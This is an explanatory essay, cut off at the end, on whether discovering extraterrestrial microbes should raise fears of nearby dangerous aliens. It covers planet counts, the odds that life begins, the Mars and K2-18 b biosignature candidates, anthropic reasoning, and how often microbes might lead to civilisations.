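# Would Finding Extraterrestrial Microbes Mean That Dangerous Aliens Are Near? The Argument from Cosmic Scale and Isolation

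## What does the argument claim, and what would count as finding microbes?

The search for life beyond Earth is mostly a search for microbes. A rover on Mars drills rock that may hold traces of ancient bacteria, planetary scientists plan missions to the ice-covered oceans of Jupiter's and Saturn's moons, and astronomers search the atmospheres of planets around other stars for gases that living things give off. In a separate search, researchers listen for radio signals and look for other signs of technology. Scientists have not yet accepted any detection from either search. Here, "microbial life" means single-celled organisms comparable to bacteria, living or fossil, and "higher life" means complex many-celled organisms, including intelligent ones.

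### The worry and the reply

Some people find the prospect of Martian microbes alarming. Life on Earth started with single cells and has since produced tigers and people with nuclear weapons. If single-celled life also exists on another world, perhaps life on many worlds has developed into dangerous animals or potential invaders, and some of them may live close enough to hurt us.

A common reply runs like this:

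1. The universe has a very large number of planets.
2. Simple life therefore probably arises on many of them.
3. Few of the planets with simple life ever produce a civilisation, meaning a species (or its machines) with technology at least equal to humanity's today.
4. Those few civilisations are very far away.
5. Distance prevents contact.
6. So finding microbes gives little reason for fear.

The word "fear" in the last line covers three questions that people often confuse: whether dangerous aliens are likely, whether finding microbes makes them more likely, and whether the discovery would be bad news for some other reason.

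Premises 3 to 5 are that civilisations are rare, distant and unable to cross the gap. They address how likely dangerous aliens are, and would do so equally well if nobody ever found a microbe. Premises 1 and 2 concern how much the discovery itself should change someone's views. A person who already expects millions of microbial worlds learns little from seeing one, but the discovery would force a large revision on anyone who thought Earth was the only living planet. None of the premises addresses other kinds of bad news. A reader could accept all five and still think the discovery a bad omen for humanity's own future, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2008.

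Premise 1 also complicates the reply, because a large number of planets makes civilisations more likely as well as microbes. For the reply to work, civilisations must be rare enough to offset the number of planets or, if they are not that rare, too distant to be a danger.

### Who argues this way

Reid (2010), of the University of Aberdeen, makes an argument close to the numbered one in *Why do we seem to be alone?*, which says that humans are safe because space is so hostile. He argues that active life can exist only in narrow shells around stars, a few light-minutes across, while the stars are light-years apart. The space between them is cold, empty and occasionally violent. For example, on 27 December 2004 astronomers detected a burst from a neutron star whose surface had ruptured, releasing as much energy in a fifth of a second as the Sun does in a quarter of a million years. Primitive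 life also seems to him comparatively easy to form, and complex life much harder and slower. He bets that we are unlikely to find another civilisation within 1,000 light-years.

Reid writes that nobody has molested us, "almost certainly" because most of the universe is hostile to intelligent life. A harsh universe makes living worlds scarce, which lowers the number of civilisations, but only the difficulty of travel protects us from a civilisation that already exists. Reid says only that older civilisations have "quite likely" failed to solve the problem of travel, so his conclusion is more confident than the support he gives for it.

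In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding recalls that about ten years earlier he had planned a short ebook called *Why We Will Never Encounter Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life*. He meant to base it on two grounds: the vast distances between stars, and the "Rare Earth" view that getting from microbes to technology takes several steps that seem to have happened only once on Earth. He still respects both grounds and thinks there are good reasons to doubt that alien intelligence is close to us, but he no longer thinks they justify his earlier extreme confidence, which he puts at over 99.99 per cent. His change of mind matters because premises 3 to 5 of the numbered argument rely on the same two grounds.

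### The argument as a product of four numbers

Most of the disagreement becomes easier to follow with some notation. Let N be the number of habitable planets in whatever region is under discussion, r the chance that one of them develops microbes, s the chance that a planet with microbes yields a civilisation, and q the chance that a civilisation becomes expansive, which means that it spreads between the stars, itself or through machines. Then:

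- N × r is the expected number of planets with microbes;
- N × r × s is the expected number of civilisations;
- N × r × s × q is the expected number of expansive civilisations.

Vinding cites research suggesting that about 300 million planets in the Milky Way could be habitable. If N is 300 million and r is one in ten, a value invented for illustration, the galaxy has 30 million microbial worlds. The expected number of civilisations is then 30 if s is one in a million, but 0.003 if s is one in ten billion, in which case humanity is very probably the only one. These values of s are also invented, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth or whether both are badly off. Finding microbes on another planet would be evidence about r but not, at least directly, about s or q, and the worry about invaders depends on all three.

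The chain descends from the Drake equation, which Frank Drake wrote down in 1961 to estimate how many civilisations in the Milky Way we might detect by their signals. Drake multiplied seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fractions of those on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology appear, and how long a civilisation keeps sending signals. Here r is his factor for life, and s combines his factors for intelligence and technology. N is the number of planets one starts with, though Drake used the letter for his answer. The chain leaves out his last factor, the lifetime, so N × r × s counts every civilisation that ever arises, including those that died out long ago. Drake didn't need q because he was interested in signals, but it is needed to assess the risk of an arrival.

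Astronomers could in principle measure two of these quantities. In *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020) calculated what a large space telescope could establish. If it examined about 60 suitable planets and found no biosignature, an observation best explained by life, on any of them, then the fraction of planets with life would be at most 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If instead all 60 had life and a later search found no technosignature, an observation best explained by technology, the same limit would apply to the fraction of planets with life that also have observable technology. That fraction is not quite the same as s, because the search would miss a civilisation that leaves no visible mark on its planet.

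Distances between stars are usually given in light-years, the distance light travels in a year, or about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light-years away. Nothing travels faster than light, so if we sent a message to a civilisation 1,000 light-years away, we would wait at least 2,000 years for a reply.

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. With so many planets and so much time, one might expect some civilisation to have spread across the galaxy by now, yet nobody has found a trace of one. Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe the paradox as the "peculiar absence of evidence" that anyone has settled the galaxy or visited the Solar System. The absence itself is called the great silence. In terms of the chain, it suggests that N × r × s × q has been small in our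 part of the universe, but it doesn't show which factor is responsible.

### Three kinds of discovery

"Scientists find alien microbes" could describe several quite different events, and they would not carry the same weight.

On Mars, the most likely find is a fossil or chemical trace in rock billions of years old, although living cells deep underground are conceivable. If scientists could bring a sample back to Earth, they could examine it with every instrument available. The weakness of this evidence is that Martian microbes might share an ancestor with life on Earth. Impacts knock rocks off both planets, and meteorites from Mars have landed here, so microbes might have travelled in either direction (the idea that organisms travel between worlds is called panspermia). A fossil that old may have kept none of the molecules that would show whether the microbes were related to life on Earth.

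Intact cells from an icy moon would be more informative, because biologists could examine their chemistry directly. Saturn's moon Enceladus sprays water from its buried ocean into space, and the Cassini spacecraft flew through the spray and found salts and organic molecules. Jupiter's moon Europa almost certainly has an ocean too. No spacecraft built to recognise a cell has yet gone to either moon. Reid points out that alien microbes might be built from mirror images of our molecules, use a different genetic code, or do without DNA altogether. He argues from this that they would fare badly on Earth, but the same features would also be strong evidence that they originated separately from life on Earth.

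Evidence from gases on a planet orbiting another star has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Shared ancestry with life on Earth is much less plausible across light-years, so a real detection would very probably mean that life had begun a second time. But nobody can fetch a sample. Astronomers instead study the starlight that passes through the planet's atmosphere when it crosses in front of its star, and identify the gases by the wavelengths they absorb. Haqq-Misra and colleagues give water vapour, oxygen, ozone, carbon dioxide and methane together as an example of a pattern that would suggest life. Even a perfect detection of that mixture would not show how complex the life was, since bacteria were putting oxygen into Earth's air for well over a billion years before there were animals.

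Separate origins matter because they are evidence about r. Life on Earth provides very little evidence about it, since we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where life had started, however rare such planets are. A second, independent origin inside our own Solar System would be striking evidence, because two successes among a handful of candidate worlds would make it hard to believe that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living chemistry, is a one-in-a-trillion accident. If the Martian microbes turned out to be related to life on Earth, we would still know of only one origin.

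### Where the candidates stand in late 2026

As of December 2026 nobody has confirmed any life beyond Earth, living or fossil. Two candidates get most of the attention.

One is a sample of Martian mudstone called Sapphire Canyon. NASA's Perseverance rover drilled it in July 2024 from a rock nicknamed Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley that once fed Jezero Crater. The rock has leopard-like spots ringed with two iron-rich minerals, vivianite, which on Earth often turns up in peat bogs and around decaying matter, and greigite, which some microbes produce. The pattern looks like the residue of reactions that pass electrons between mud and organic matter, and microbes can live off such reactions.

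NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, announced the result in September 2025, when the analysis appeared in the journal *Nature*. JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) defines a "potential biosignature" as something that might have a biological origin but needs more study before anyone can conclude whether life was present. The same minerals can form without life, through sustained heat, acidity, or organic compounds that bind the ingredients. The rocks show no evidence of heat or acid, but it is unknown whether organic compounds could have produced the minerals at low temperature. Katie Stack Morgan, the mission's project scientist, called the non-living explanations less likely but said that the team could not rule them out. NASA also pointed to its seven-step Confidence of Life Detection scale, which runs from detecting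 a possible signal to independent follow-up, as a guide to how strongly such a result supports a claim of life.

In June 2026, *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules* (Thompson, 2026) reported that rover data had confirmed macromolecular carbon (carbon locked up in large, complex molecules) in the same outcrop. Both microbes and one of the lifeless routes on JPL's list would have needed organic carbon, so the finding is not decisive. According to *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026), the molecules could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and only samples brought back to Earth can settle which. Even amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are common both with life and without it, according to a recent review of prebiotic chemistry summarised in *From Searching For Extraterrestrial Biosignatures To Exploring The Origins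 Of Life* (Cowing, 2026).

The samples will not reach Earth soon. *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026) gives the last estimate for NASA's joint plan with the European Space Agency as about $11 billion, with arrival in 2040. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reported in November that the agency was starting again after high costs had ended its earlier efforts. A strategy team will begin work in January 2027 and deliver its final report in the winter of 2027–2028. The report will recommend a way to fetch the rocks, but the mission will still have to be funded, built and flown.

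The other candidate is K2-18 b, a planet about 124 light-years away with 2.6 times Earth's radius and 8.6 times its mass. It may have an ocean under a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. A Cambridge group led by Nikku Madhusudhan used the James Webb Space Telescope to look for dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a gas that on Earth comes mainly from living things, especially marine plankton. They reported a weak hint of DMS in 2023. In April 2025, using a different instrument on the telescope, they reported a stronger hint of DMS or a close chemical relative. They put the strength of this second signal at about three sigma, which, taken at face value, means that noise alone would produce such a signal roughly three times in a thousand.

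Other astronomers questioned the figure almost immediately. It came from comparing a model atmosphere that included the sulfur gases with one that left them out, and *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres* (Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such results depend on which models are compared. Ten candidate gases give 1,024 possible mixtures and more than half a million pairs to compare. When the team allowed for 21 gases, no single gas reached even two sigma, and models with no biosignature gas fitted as well or better. Astronomers had also misidentified a gas on the same planet before. Four analyses of Hubble data had found water vapour at between 3.3 and 3.9 sigma, but Webb observations showed that the absorption came from methane. A further reanalysis, *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), used all the Webb spectra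 then available and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

New observations did not confirm the claim. Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues (2025), in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b*, observed the planet crossing in front of its star four more times, in the near infrared. They firmly detected methane and carbon dioxide but found only marginal signals of DMS, below about two sigma unless they assumed a strong haze. Madhusudhan co-wrote the paper. Their chemical models also produced DMS without life in deep hydrogen-rich atmospheres, and they could not tell whether K2-18 b has such an atmosphere or a thin one over an ocean. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) likewise treats DMS as an ambiguous sign of life, because chemists have proposed ways it could form without life.

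The Cambridge group has since made a better argument that the signal is real. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, reasoned that if an instrumental fault had caused the features, similar ones should appear on every planet the instrument observes. They searched ten planets for more than 150 trace gases. They found hints of complex molecules on K2-18 b and two similar temperate planets, but on none of the other seven, which are too hot or too large for life. That is decent evidence against an instrumental fault, though it does not identify the molecule. A model with DMS is favored over one without it by odds of about 9 to 1 to about 270 to 1, depending on how astronomers process the raw data. Chloroethane and diethyl sulfide also pass this test under every processing method, and chloroethane sometimes does better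 than DMS. Binet and colleagues ask for more observations before anyone names the molecule or decides whether life made it. All the mid-infrared data on K2-18 b still come from a single 2.7-hour crossing of its star on 25 April 2024.

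## Does the number of planets make microbial life common?

The reply's first premise is that there are a very large number of planets, and its second is that many of them have simple life. Astronomers have good evidence for the first, but the second also depends on r, the chance that a habitable planet develops microbes, and serious estimates of r differ by dozens of powers of ten.

### How many habitable planets there are

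Astronomers usually count a planet as potentially habitable if it is rocky and lies in its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which liquid water could last on the surface. Most estimates of how common these planets are use data from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which monitored more than 150,000 stars between 2009 and 2013 for the slight dimming caused when a planet crosses in front of its star.

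Vinding's figure of 300 million potentially habitable planets in the Milky Way is a minimum. NASA's 2020 announcement, *About Half of Sun-Like Stars Could Host Rocky, Potentially Habitable Planets*, bases it on the most cautious reading of the Kepler data, in which 7 per cent of Sun-like stars have such a planet. At the expected rate of about 50 per cent, N would be about two billion. The analysis behind the announcement, *The Occurrence of Rocky Habitable Zone Planets Around Solar-Like Stars* (2020), estimates an average of 0.37 to 0.60 such planets per star for a narrowly defined habitable zone, with error bars from 0.16 to 1.5.

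Other groups have got very different answers from the same telescope. Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, compare a dozen estimates of this number, which astronomers call η⊕, and find that the highest published values are about 100 times the lowest. The main reason is that Kepler's data fell just short of what a reliable estimate needs. The Kepler team required three crossings to count a planet as detected, and a planet like Earth crosses its star only once a year. Most Sun-like stars also flicker more than the Sun, which hid small planets. Faulty electronics and temperature changes produced false signals that repeated every 372.5 days, the length of the telescope's own orbit and very close to the year of an Earth twin. Eight years of observation would have made up for the noise, but the pointing system failed after four.

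Astronomers therefore have to extrapolate from planets on shorter orbits. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026), for example, fits a model to planets that circle their stars in less than 100 days and extends it to orbits of 238 to 867 days. In versions where the planets orbit the fainter star of an unresolved pair, the estimate is roughly 11 to 25 habitable-zone planets per hundred stars.

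*Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) combines the history of star formation with the frequency of planets around different kinds of star. It estimates that the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us, contains about 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, of which about 10¹⁸ are habitable. The second figure excludes the planets of red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about 80 per cent of all stars, because flares may strip those planets of air and water. It also accounts for exploding stars and other violent events, which reduce the number by only a factor of a few. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) gives a similar total of about 5 × 10²⁰ rocky planets, 98 per cent of them around red dwarfs.

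All these counts omit the buried oceans of moons like Europa and Enceladus, which are far outside the Sun's habitable zone. If microbes can live there, N is even larger. But even a 100-fold error in N is small compared with the uncertainty in r.

### The chance of at least one

If a habitable planet has a chance r of developing microbes, it has a chance 1 − r of staying lifeless. Suppose that what happens on one planet has no effect on the others. The chance that all N planets stay lifeless is then 1 − r multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − r)^N, and the chance that at least one of them develops microbes is:

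1 − (1 − r)^N

For small r this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Nr), so the chance depends only on N × r, the expected number of planets with life. When this product is well above 1, life on at least one planet is almost certain. When it equals 1, the chance is 63 per cent. When it is far below 1, the chance is about equal to the product. N excludes Earth, since we already know Earth has life.

| r | Milky Way, N = 3 × 10⁸ | Observable universe, N = 10¹⁸ |
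|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 300,000 living planets expected; at least one is certain for practical purposes | 10¹⁵ expected; certain |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0003 expected; a 0.03 per cent chance of at least one | 1 million expected; certain |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²² expected; practically no chance | 10⁻¹² expected; a chance of one in a trillion |

In the middle row, life exists elsewhere but is not common. With r at one in a trillion, the observable universe has a million planets with life, but that is only about one for every 3,000 galaxies like ours, so nobody on Earth would ever find one. Finding microbes on Mars, or on a planet whose air a telescope can study, would be realistic only if r were many orders of magnitude higher.

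So to argue from the number of planets to life elsewhere in the galaxy, we need some reason to think r is above about one in 300 million. Counting planets can't provide that reason, since the count would be the same whether life started on all of them or only on ours.

### Why r could be extremely small

A value like 10⁻³⁰ could be realistic even though the ingredients of life are common, because they are hard to put together. Natural selection can't begin until something copies itself and passes on its variations, so chance or ordinary chemistry has to produce the first copier. Many biologists think it was RNA, a chain of four kinds of units called nucleotides. RNA can store information, as DNA does, and speed up chemical reactions, as proteins do. But only a tiny share of RNA sequences could copy RNA.

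Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, calculated how often chance alone would produce a chain of nucleotides that can copy itself. Chains shorter than about 25 nucleotides have no specific function, and self-copying becomes plausible only above 40 to 60. A chain of 40 has 4⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁴. Chains that long would also hardly ever form, because in Totani's model nucleotides join the chain one at a time, and chains become rarer with each one added. This fits recent laboratory experiments, which have reliably made chains of only about ten nucleotides.

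He then assumed 10²⁵ available nucleotides per planet, a new round of chain-building every year for 500 million years, and one habitable planet for every ten stars. If life needed a chain of only 21 nucleotides, it would start about once per star on average. If it needed 32, it would start on average once in the observable universe, which has 10²² stars. If it needed 40, one origin would take 10³⁹ stars, which makes r about 10⁻³⁸.

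We could still be here if r were that low. Cosmologists think the early universe went through a burst of rapid expansion called inflation. If inflation lasted twice as long as the minimum needed to explain what we observe, the universe contains about 10¹⁰⁰ stars, nearly all of them too far away for us ever to see. Life would start somewhere by chance, and whoever evolved there would find no other life in the part of the universe they could see. The biologist Koonin made a related argument in 2007 in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*. He thought that evolution could not begin without machinery for both copying genes and translating them into proteins, and that such a system would almost never arise by chance in any given region.

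These tiny values depend on the assumption that chains grow at random and start again from nothing each year. Totani also tried a version in which a fifth of the chains survive each round and keep growing, for five rounds. In that version, a chain of 42 units could plausibly form somewhere in the observable universe.

Biochemists have also found a much smaller copier since then. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) started with trillions of random RNA sequences and, after 18 rounds of selection, obtained QT45, a copier of just 45 nucleotides. Earlier copiers had 150 to 300 and could not copy themselves. In ice, QT45 made its complementary strand (the template for a new copy) and, in a separate reaction, made itself. Each reaction took 72 days and had a yield of about 0.2 per cent. This falls short of self-sustaining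 replication, and the team had to supply ready-made blocks of three nucleotides, plus one block of six for the self-copy. Still, they estimate that about one random sequence in 10¹⁶ would fold into a molecule of this type. Totani's main calculation assumes that only one of all possible sequences works, which for a chain of 45 means one in 10²⁷.

Neither paper combines the two results, but they can be combined with simple arithmetic. For a chain of 45, Totani's original assumptions require about 10⁵⁰ stars per origin of life. With the abundance that Gianni and colleagues estimate, the figure drops to about 10³⁹. Assuming that chains can also keep growing over five rounds lowers it by another 24 powers of ten, to about 10¹⁵. That would mean ten million origins in the observable universe, but only one per 10,000 galaxies. A more efficient chemical route, if one exists, could bring r close to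 1, and Totani accepts that his calculation can't rule this out.

### Does our own existence count as evidence?

Chemistry barely constrains r. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we can't infer how common life is from Earth, the one planet known to have it, because observers always find life on their own planet, however rare life is. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, restates this argument in terms of probability. Whether the origin of life is easy or hard, the chance that we find life on our own planet is 1, because otherwise we would not be here to look. Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses favors neither, so finding life on Earth should leave us exactly as unsure as we were before.

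Whitmire thinks that this mishandles "old evidence", meaning evidence we had before testing the hypothesis. When a fair coin has landed heads three times, we still put the probability of that result at one in eight, as it was before the tosses, rather than at 1. Whitmire wants to ask in the same way how probable life on Earth was before it began. He adds that the time life takes to start depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Since the two have little to do with each other, one is probably much longer than the other. If life takes much less time to start than planets stay habitable, life on Earth was nearly certain. If it takes much more, the chance was below one in ten. The existence of life on Earth then favors the first case by more than 10 to 1, and someone who began undecided should end up more than 91 per cent confident that life starts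 easily.

Whitmire is right that old evidence can count, but the coin example omits the selection effect that worried Carter. Someone who throws three tails can still report it, whereas nobody reports from a planet where life failed to start. A survey that interviews only lottery winners is a closer comparison. Each of them was unlikely to win, but if enough people bought tickets, the interviewer learns almost nothing about the odds from the fact that they all won. Whitmire answers that Earth was a typical lifeless planet before life began, which is true, but we are discussing Earth rather than some other planet because life began here.

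His reasoning would also prove too much. Life on this particular planet would be 10³⁰ times less probable if r were 10⁻³⁰ than if r were close to 1, so we could conclude from our existence alone, without any astronomy or chemistry, that life is common. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give a similar example in which a woman called Alice has spent her whole life in a jail cell. If she counts her existence as evidence in the simplest way, she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Some philosophers accept this kind of conclusion, but Brewer and colleagues take it as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

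They propose that Alice should take account of two facts: that she exists, and that she is this particular observer among all observers. A universe with more observers makes the first fact more probable and the second less probable by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. This leaves the chance that the universe contains any observers at all, which is given by the same at-least-one formula, with r replaced by the chance that a planet produces observers. Our existence is therefore evidence against values far below 1/N, but it doesn't help us choose among the higher values. N here covers the whole universe, including the part we can't see, so this lower bound could be extremely low.

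Even if Whitmire were right, the consequences for r would be modest. In their March paper, *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) accept his argument and treat humanity as one observed event in a counting experiment. If the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). For that chance to be at least 5 per cent, n must be above 0.051, which Baak and Snoek take as a lower limit with 95 per cent confidence. The matching limit for the Milky Way is 8 × 10⁻¹³.

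Their limit applies to civilisations, and it constrains r only because life must arise on a planet before a civilisation can. Divided among 10¹⁸ habitable planets, the limit requires r to be above roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁰. At that value, Earth would almost certainly be the only planet with life in the galaxy. The limit also assumes that humanity had to appear within the observable universe. If the whole universe is as large as Totani supposes, we only had to appear somewhere in it, and the part we can observe would be centred on us wherever we appeared.

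### Does the early start help?

Life also seems to have started early on Earth, and the date carries information that the bare fact of life does not. It is subject to a selection effect too. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, planets where life started late will seldom produce anyone to notice. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, developed a method that takes this into account. It compares the hypothesis that life starts rapidly with the hypothesis that it starts slowly, relative to the time a planet like Earth stays habitable. With the dates we have, the odds in favor of a rapid start are at least:

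T / 2t

T is the total lifetime of Earth's biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the delay between the first oceans, 4.4 billion years ago, and the earliest evidence of life. If life starts easily, we would expect it to appear almost at once. If it was a rare accident, it could have happened at any time in T, and the chance that it happened within the first t years would be only t/T. The factor of 2 corrects for selection, because when intelligence is also slow to evolve, planets with observers are about twice as likely to have had such an early start.

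Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, applied the formula to three dates. Microfossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of 3.8:1, and carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago give about 9:1. The third date, 4.2 billion years ago, comes from a 2024 study of the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends. The study dated the ancestor from genes that had already duplicated by then, using fossils and isotopes to calibrate how fast genes change. This date gives odds of about 13:1, above the 10:1 that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence. Changing the assumed lifetime of the biosphere never brings the odds below 11:1, and they are still at least 9:1 if life began on Mars and travelled here.

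The result depends on the date of the common ancestor, which Kipping warns may not survive scrutiny. It also depends on the assumption that intelligence required only one slow step after life began. With four very slow steps, the same reasoning gives odds of about 5:1.

Even at 13:1, the odds are only the factor by which the evidence should multiply whatever odds one started with, not the probability that life starts rapidly. A person who began undecided would end up about 93 per cent confident. But someone who takes Totani's calculation seriously might spread their belief evenly over thirty powers of ten, only the highest of which counts as rapid. They would start with a probability of one in thirty, and the evidence would raise it to about 31 per cent, which is a big change but still leaves a slow start more likely than not.

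A rapid start to life on early Earth also doesn't mean that r is high. N is the number of planets of suitable size at a suitable distance from their stars, and astronomers don't know how many of these planets have ever had oceans, let alone the same chemistry as early Earth. Kipping says such conditions could be incredibly rare, in which case life might start quickly wherever they occur and still be rare overall.

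Brewer and colleagues use similar mathematics but reach a more cautious conclusion. They assume that life starts at a constant rate per planet and calculate how well each possible rate predicts an origin half a billion years after Earth formed. The best fit is about two origins per billion years. At lower rates the fit worsens and then levels off, because the timing of a very unlikely event is a matter of luck, and an early start is no more surprising at one extremely low rate than at another. In the two versions of the formula that they compare, the best rate is only about three to seven times better supported than a rate a trillion trillion times lower. An early start therefore doesn't rule out very low rates and barely helps distinguish between them. This is compatible with Kipping's result, since a factor of 13 wouldn't rule out very low rates either.

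### What a second origin would add

One independent origin of life somewhere else would be far stronger evidence. Spiegel and Turner argue in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) that Carter's objection wouldn't apply, because our existence doesn't depend on there being life on another planet. They add that evidence of a separate origin on Earth, such as a group of microbes unrelated to all the others, would be just as informative.

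Suppose the Solar System has five other worlds where life might have started, and we could examine them all perfectly. If r is one in ten, the chance of at least one independent origin among them is about 41 per cent. If r is one in a trillion, that chance is five in a trillion. A count of planets doesn't favor either value, but finding an independent origin would favor the higher one by about 80 billion to 1. By comparison, Kipping's ratio for the early start of life on Earth is 13 to 1.

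The risk of error would limit the strength of the evidence. If there were one chance in a thousand that contamination or lifeless chemistry would fool the researchers, the ratio would fall to about 400 to 1. It would fall much further if they couldn't rule out that the microbes shared an ancestor with life on Earth, though this is less of a concern for life around another star. Kipping estimates that an object from interstellar space hits Earth about once every 200 million years. Since life appeared here within about 200 million years of the first oceans, nearly every such object would have to carry living organisms for interstellar objects to be a plausible source of life on Earth.

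A second origin would also show that something was wrong with the assumption that RNA chains grow at random. Totani himself says it would suggest an unknown process that builds long chains much faster than chance. He adds that intermediate values of r would be a strange coincidence, since lengthening the required chain from 21 to 32 reduces the number of origins from one per star to one in the observable universe. Life should therefore be either very easy or very hard to start, and a second example nearby would suggest that it is very easy. It would still be unclear why nobody has found signs of several origins on Earth or produced a new one in the laboratory. Existing organisms may eat the ingredients before new life can form, and laboratory experiments have had decades rather than millions of years.

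Finding nothing would be less informative. Five lifeless worlds would count against an r close to 1, but we would expect them whether r is one in a thousand or 10⁻³⁰.

### Would microbes elsewhere be like ours?

People who give this reply sometimes add that microbes elsewhere would be similar to those on Earth. This is hard to test with only one example of life. All known life descends from one ancestor, so a feature that every organism shares could be essential to life or just happen to have been inherited. Better clues come from what chemistry produces without life, which features have arisen more than once, and which ones organisms or chemists have changed.

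Life elsewhere probably shares the broad outlines of life on Earth. Carbon forms a greater variety of large, stable molecules than any other element, and water is a common and very good solvent. Carbon-rich meteorites contain amino acids and some of the bases that make up RNA and DNA, so other young planets would receive much the same ingredients. Life needs a source of energy, some way to keep its molecules together, and a molecule that can store a lot of information. The simplest cells would also tend to be small, because without internal transport they depend on molecules drifting in and out.

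Chemistry may also favor particular solutions at a finer scale. Gianni and colleagues compared QT45 with an unrelated RNA copier more than five times its size and found that the two touch the strand being copied at many of the same places. They suggest that this may be convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar features. But both molecules are RNA, and researchers selected both for the same task, so the result is weak evidence about whether life has to use RNA.

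Other features look accidental. Amino acids and sugars come in mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its RNA and DNA from right-handed sugars. Totani suggests that a chain may work only if all its units have the same handedness, which would explain why life uses only one form of each but not why it uses that particular form. Handedness can differ even on Earth, where bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of simple cells, build their membranes on backbones of opposite handedness. The genetic code, which matches three-letter "words" in genes to amino acids, is not entirely arbitrary, since its layout reduces the effect of copying errors. But some organisms use slightly different versions, and biologists have made bacteria that survive with others. Chemists have also built molecules other than DNA and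 RNA that can store genetic information.

Microbes from a separate origin could well resemble bacteria in size and way of life but have quite different chemistry. Biologists could use chemical features that arose by accident to tell whether Martian microbes were related to us. Sharing our molecular handedness would be weak evidence, because two separate origins would match half the time if the choice were random. An identical genetic code would be much stronger evidence, since it would be almost impossible to explain without a common ancestor.

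## How often would microbes lead to intelligent life?

If the Martian rock does hold fossils, they have a separate origin, and r is high, the reply depends on s, the chance that a planet with microbes produces a civilisation. Earth is again the only example, so most of the evidence comes from how long each stage of evolution took here and how many times each innovation arose.

### A planet seen at a random moment

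Life on Earth is about four billion years old, and animals appeared only in the last 600 million years or so. If a hundred travellers had each landed here at a random time since life began, about 85 would have found nothing bigger than microbes and simple seaweeds. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so only about one traveller in 13,000 would have met a human. Radio is little more than a century old, so only about one in 40 million would have arrived after its invention.

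The first inhabited planet astronomers find will probably be a microbial one, even if every microbial planet eventually produces a civilisation. If all 30 million microbial worlds in the earlier illustration were copies of Earth, observed at random points in a four-billion-year history that includes one century of radio, we would expect 0.75 of them to be transmitting now.

The weak part of this calculation is the century-long duration, because we know when radio began on Earth but not when it will end. If civilisations typically last a million years, the expected number rises to 7,500. Earth will probably stay habitable for another billion years, and if technology lasted that long, it would occupy a fifth of the planet's inhabited history. The snapshot also doesn't measure s, which counts every civilisation that ever arises. And it leaves out civilisations that spread to planets where they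 didn't evolve, where a traveller could meet them.

A preprint summarised in *The Long-term Persistence Of Microbial Biospheres Introduces A Temporal Bias* (Cowing, 2026) points out that the last factor in the Drake equation, the lifetime, covers only the period when a civilisation is detectable, which may be a tiny part of a planet's biological history. The preprint gives every stage of life a lifetime, called its residence time. Microbes can survive on extremely little energy and have survived every planetary upheaval on Earth, so their residence time is very long. All else being equal, microbial worlds should outnumber technological ones at any moment by the ratio of the two residence times. The preprint presents this as a hypothesis, and the numbers in its main diagram are illustrative. It also cautions that life could be common but hard to detect, since microbes on a planet like Proxima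 Centauri b might give off only weak or intermittent signs.

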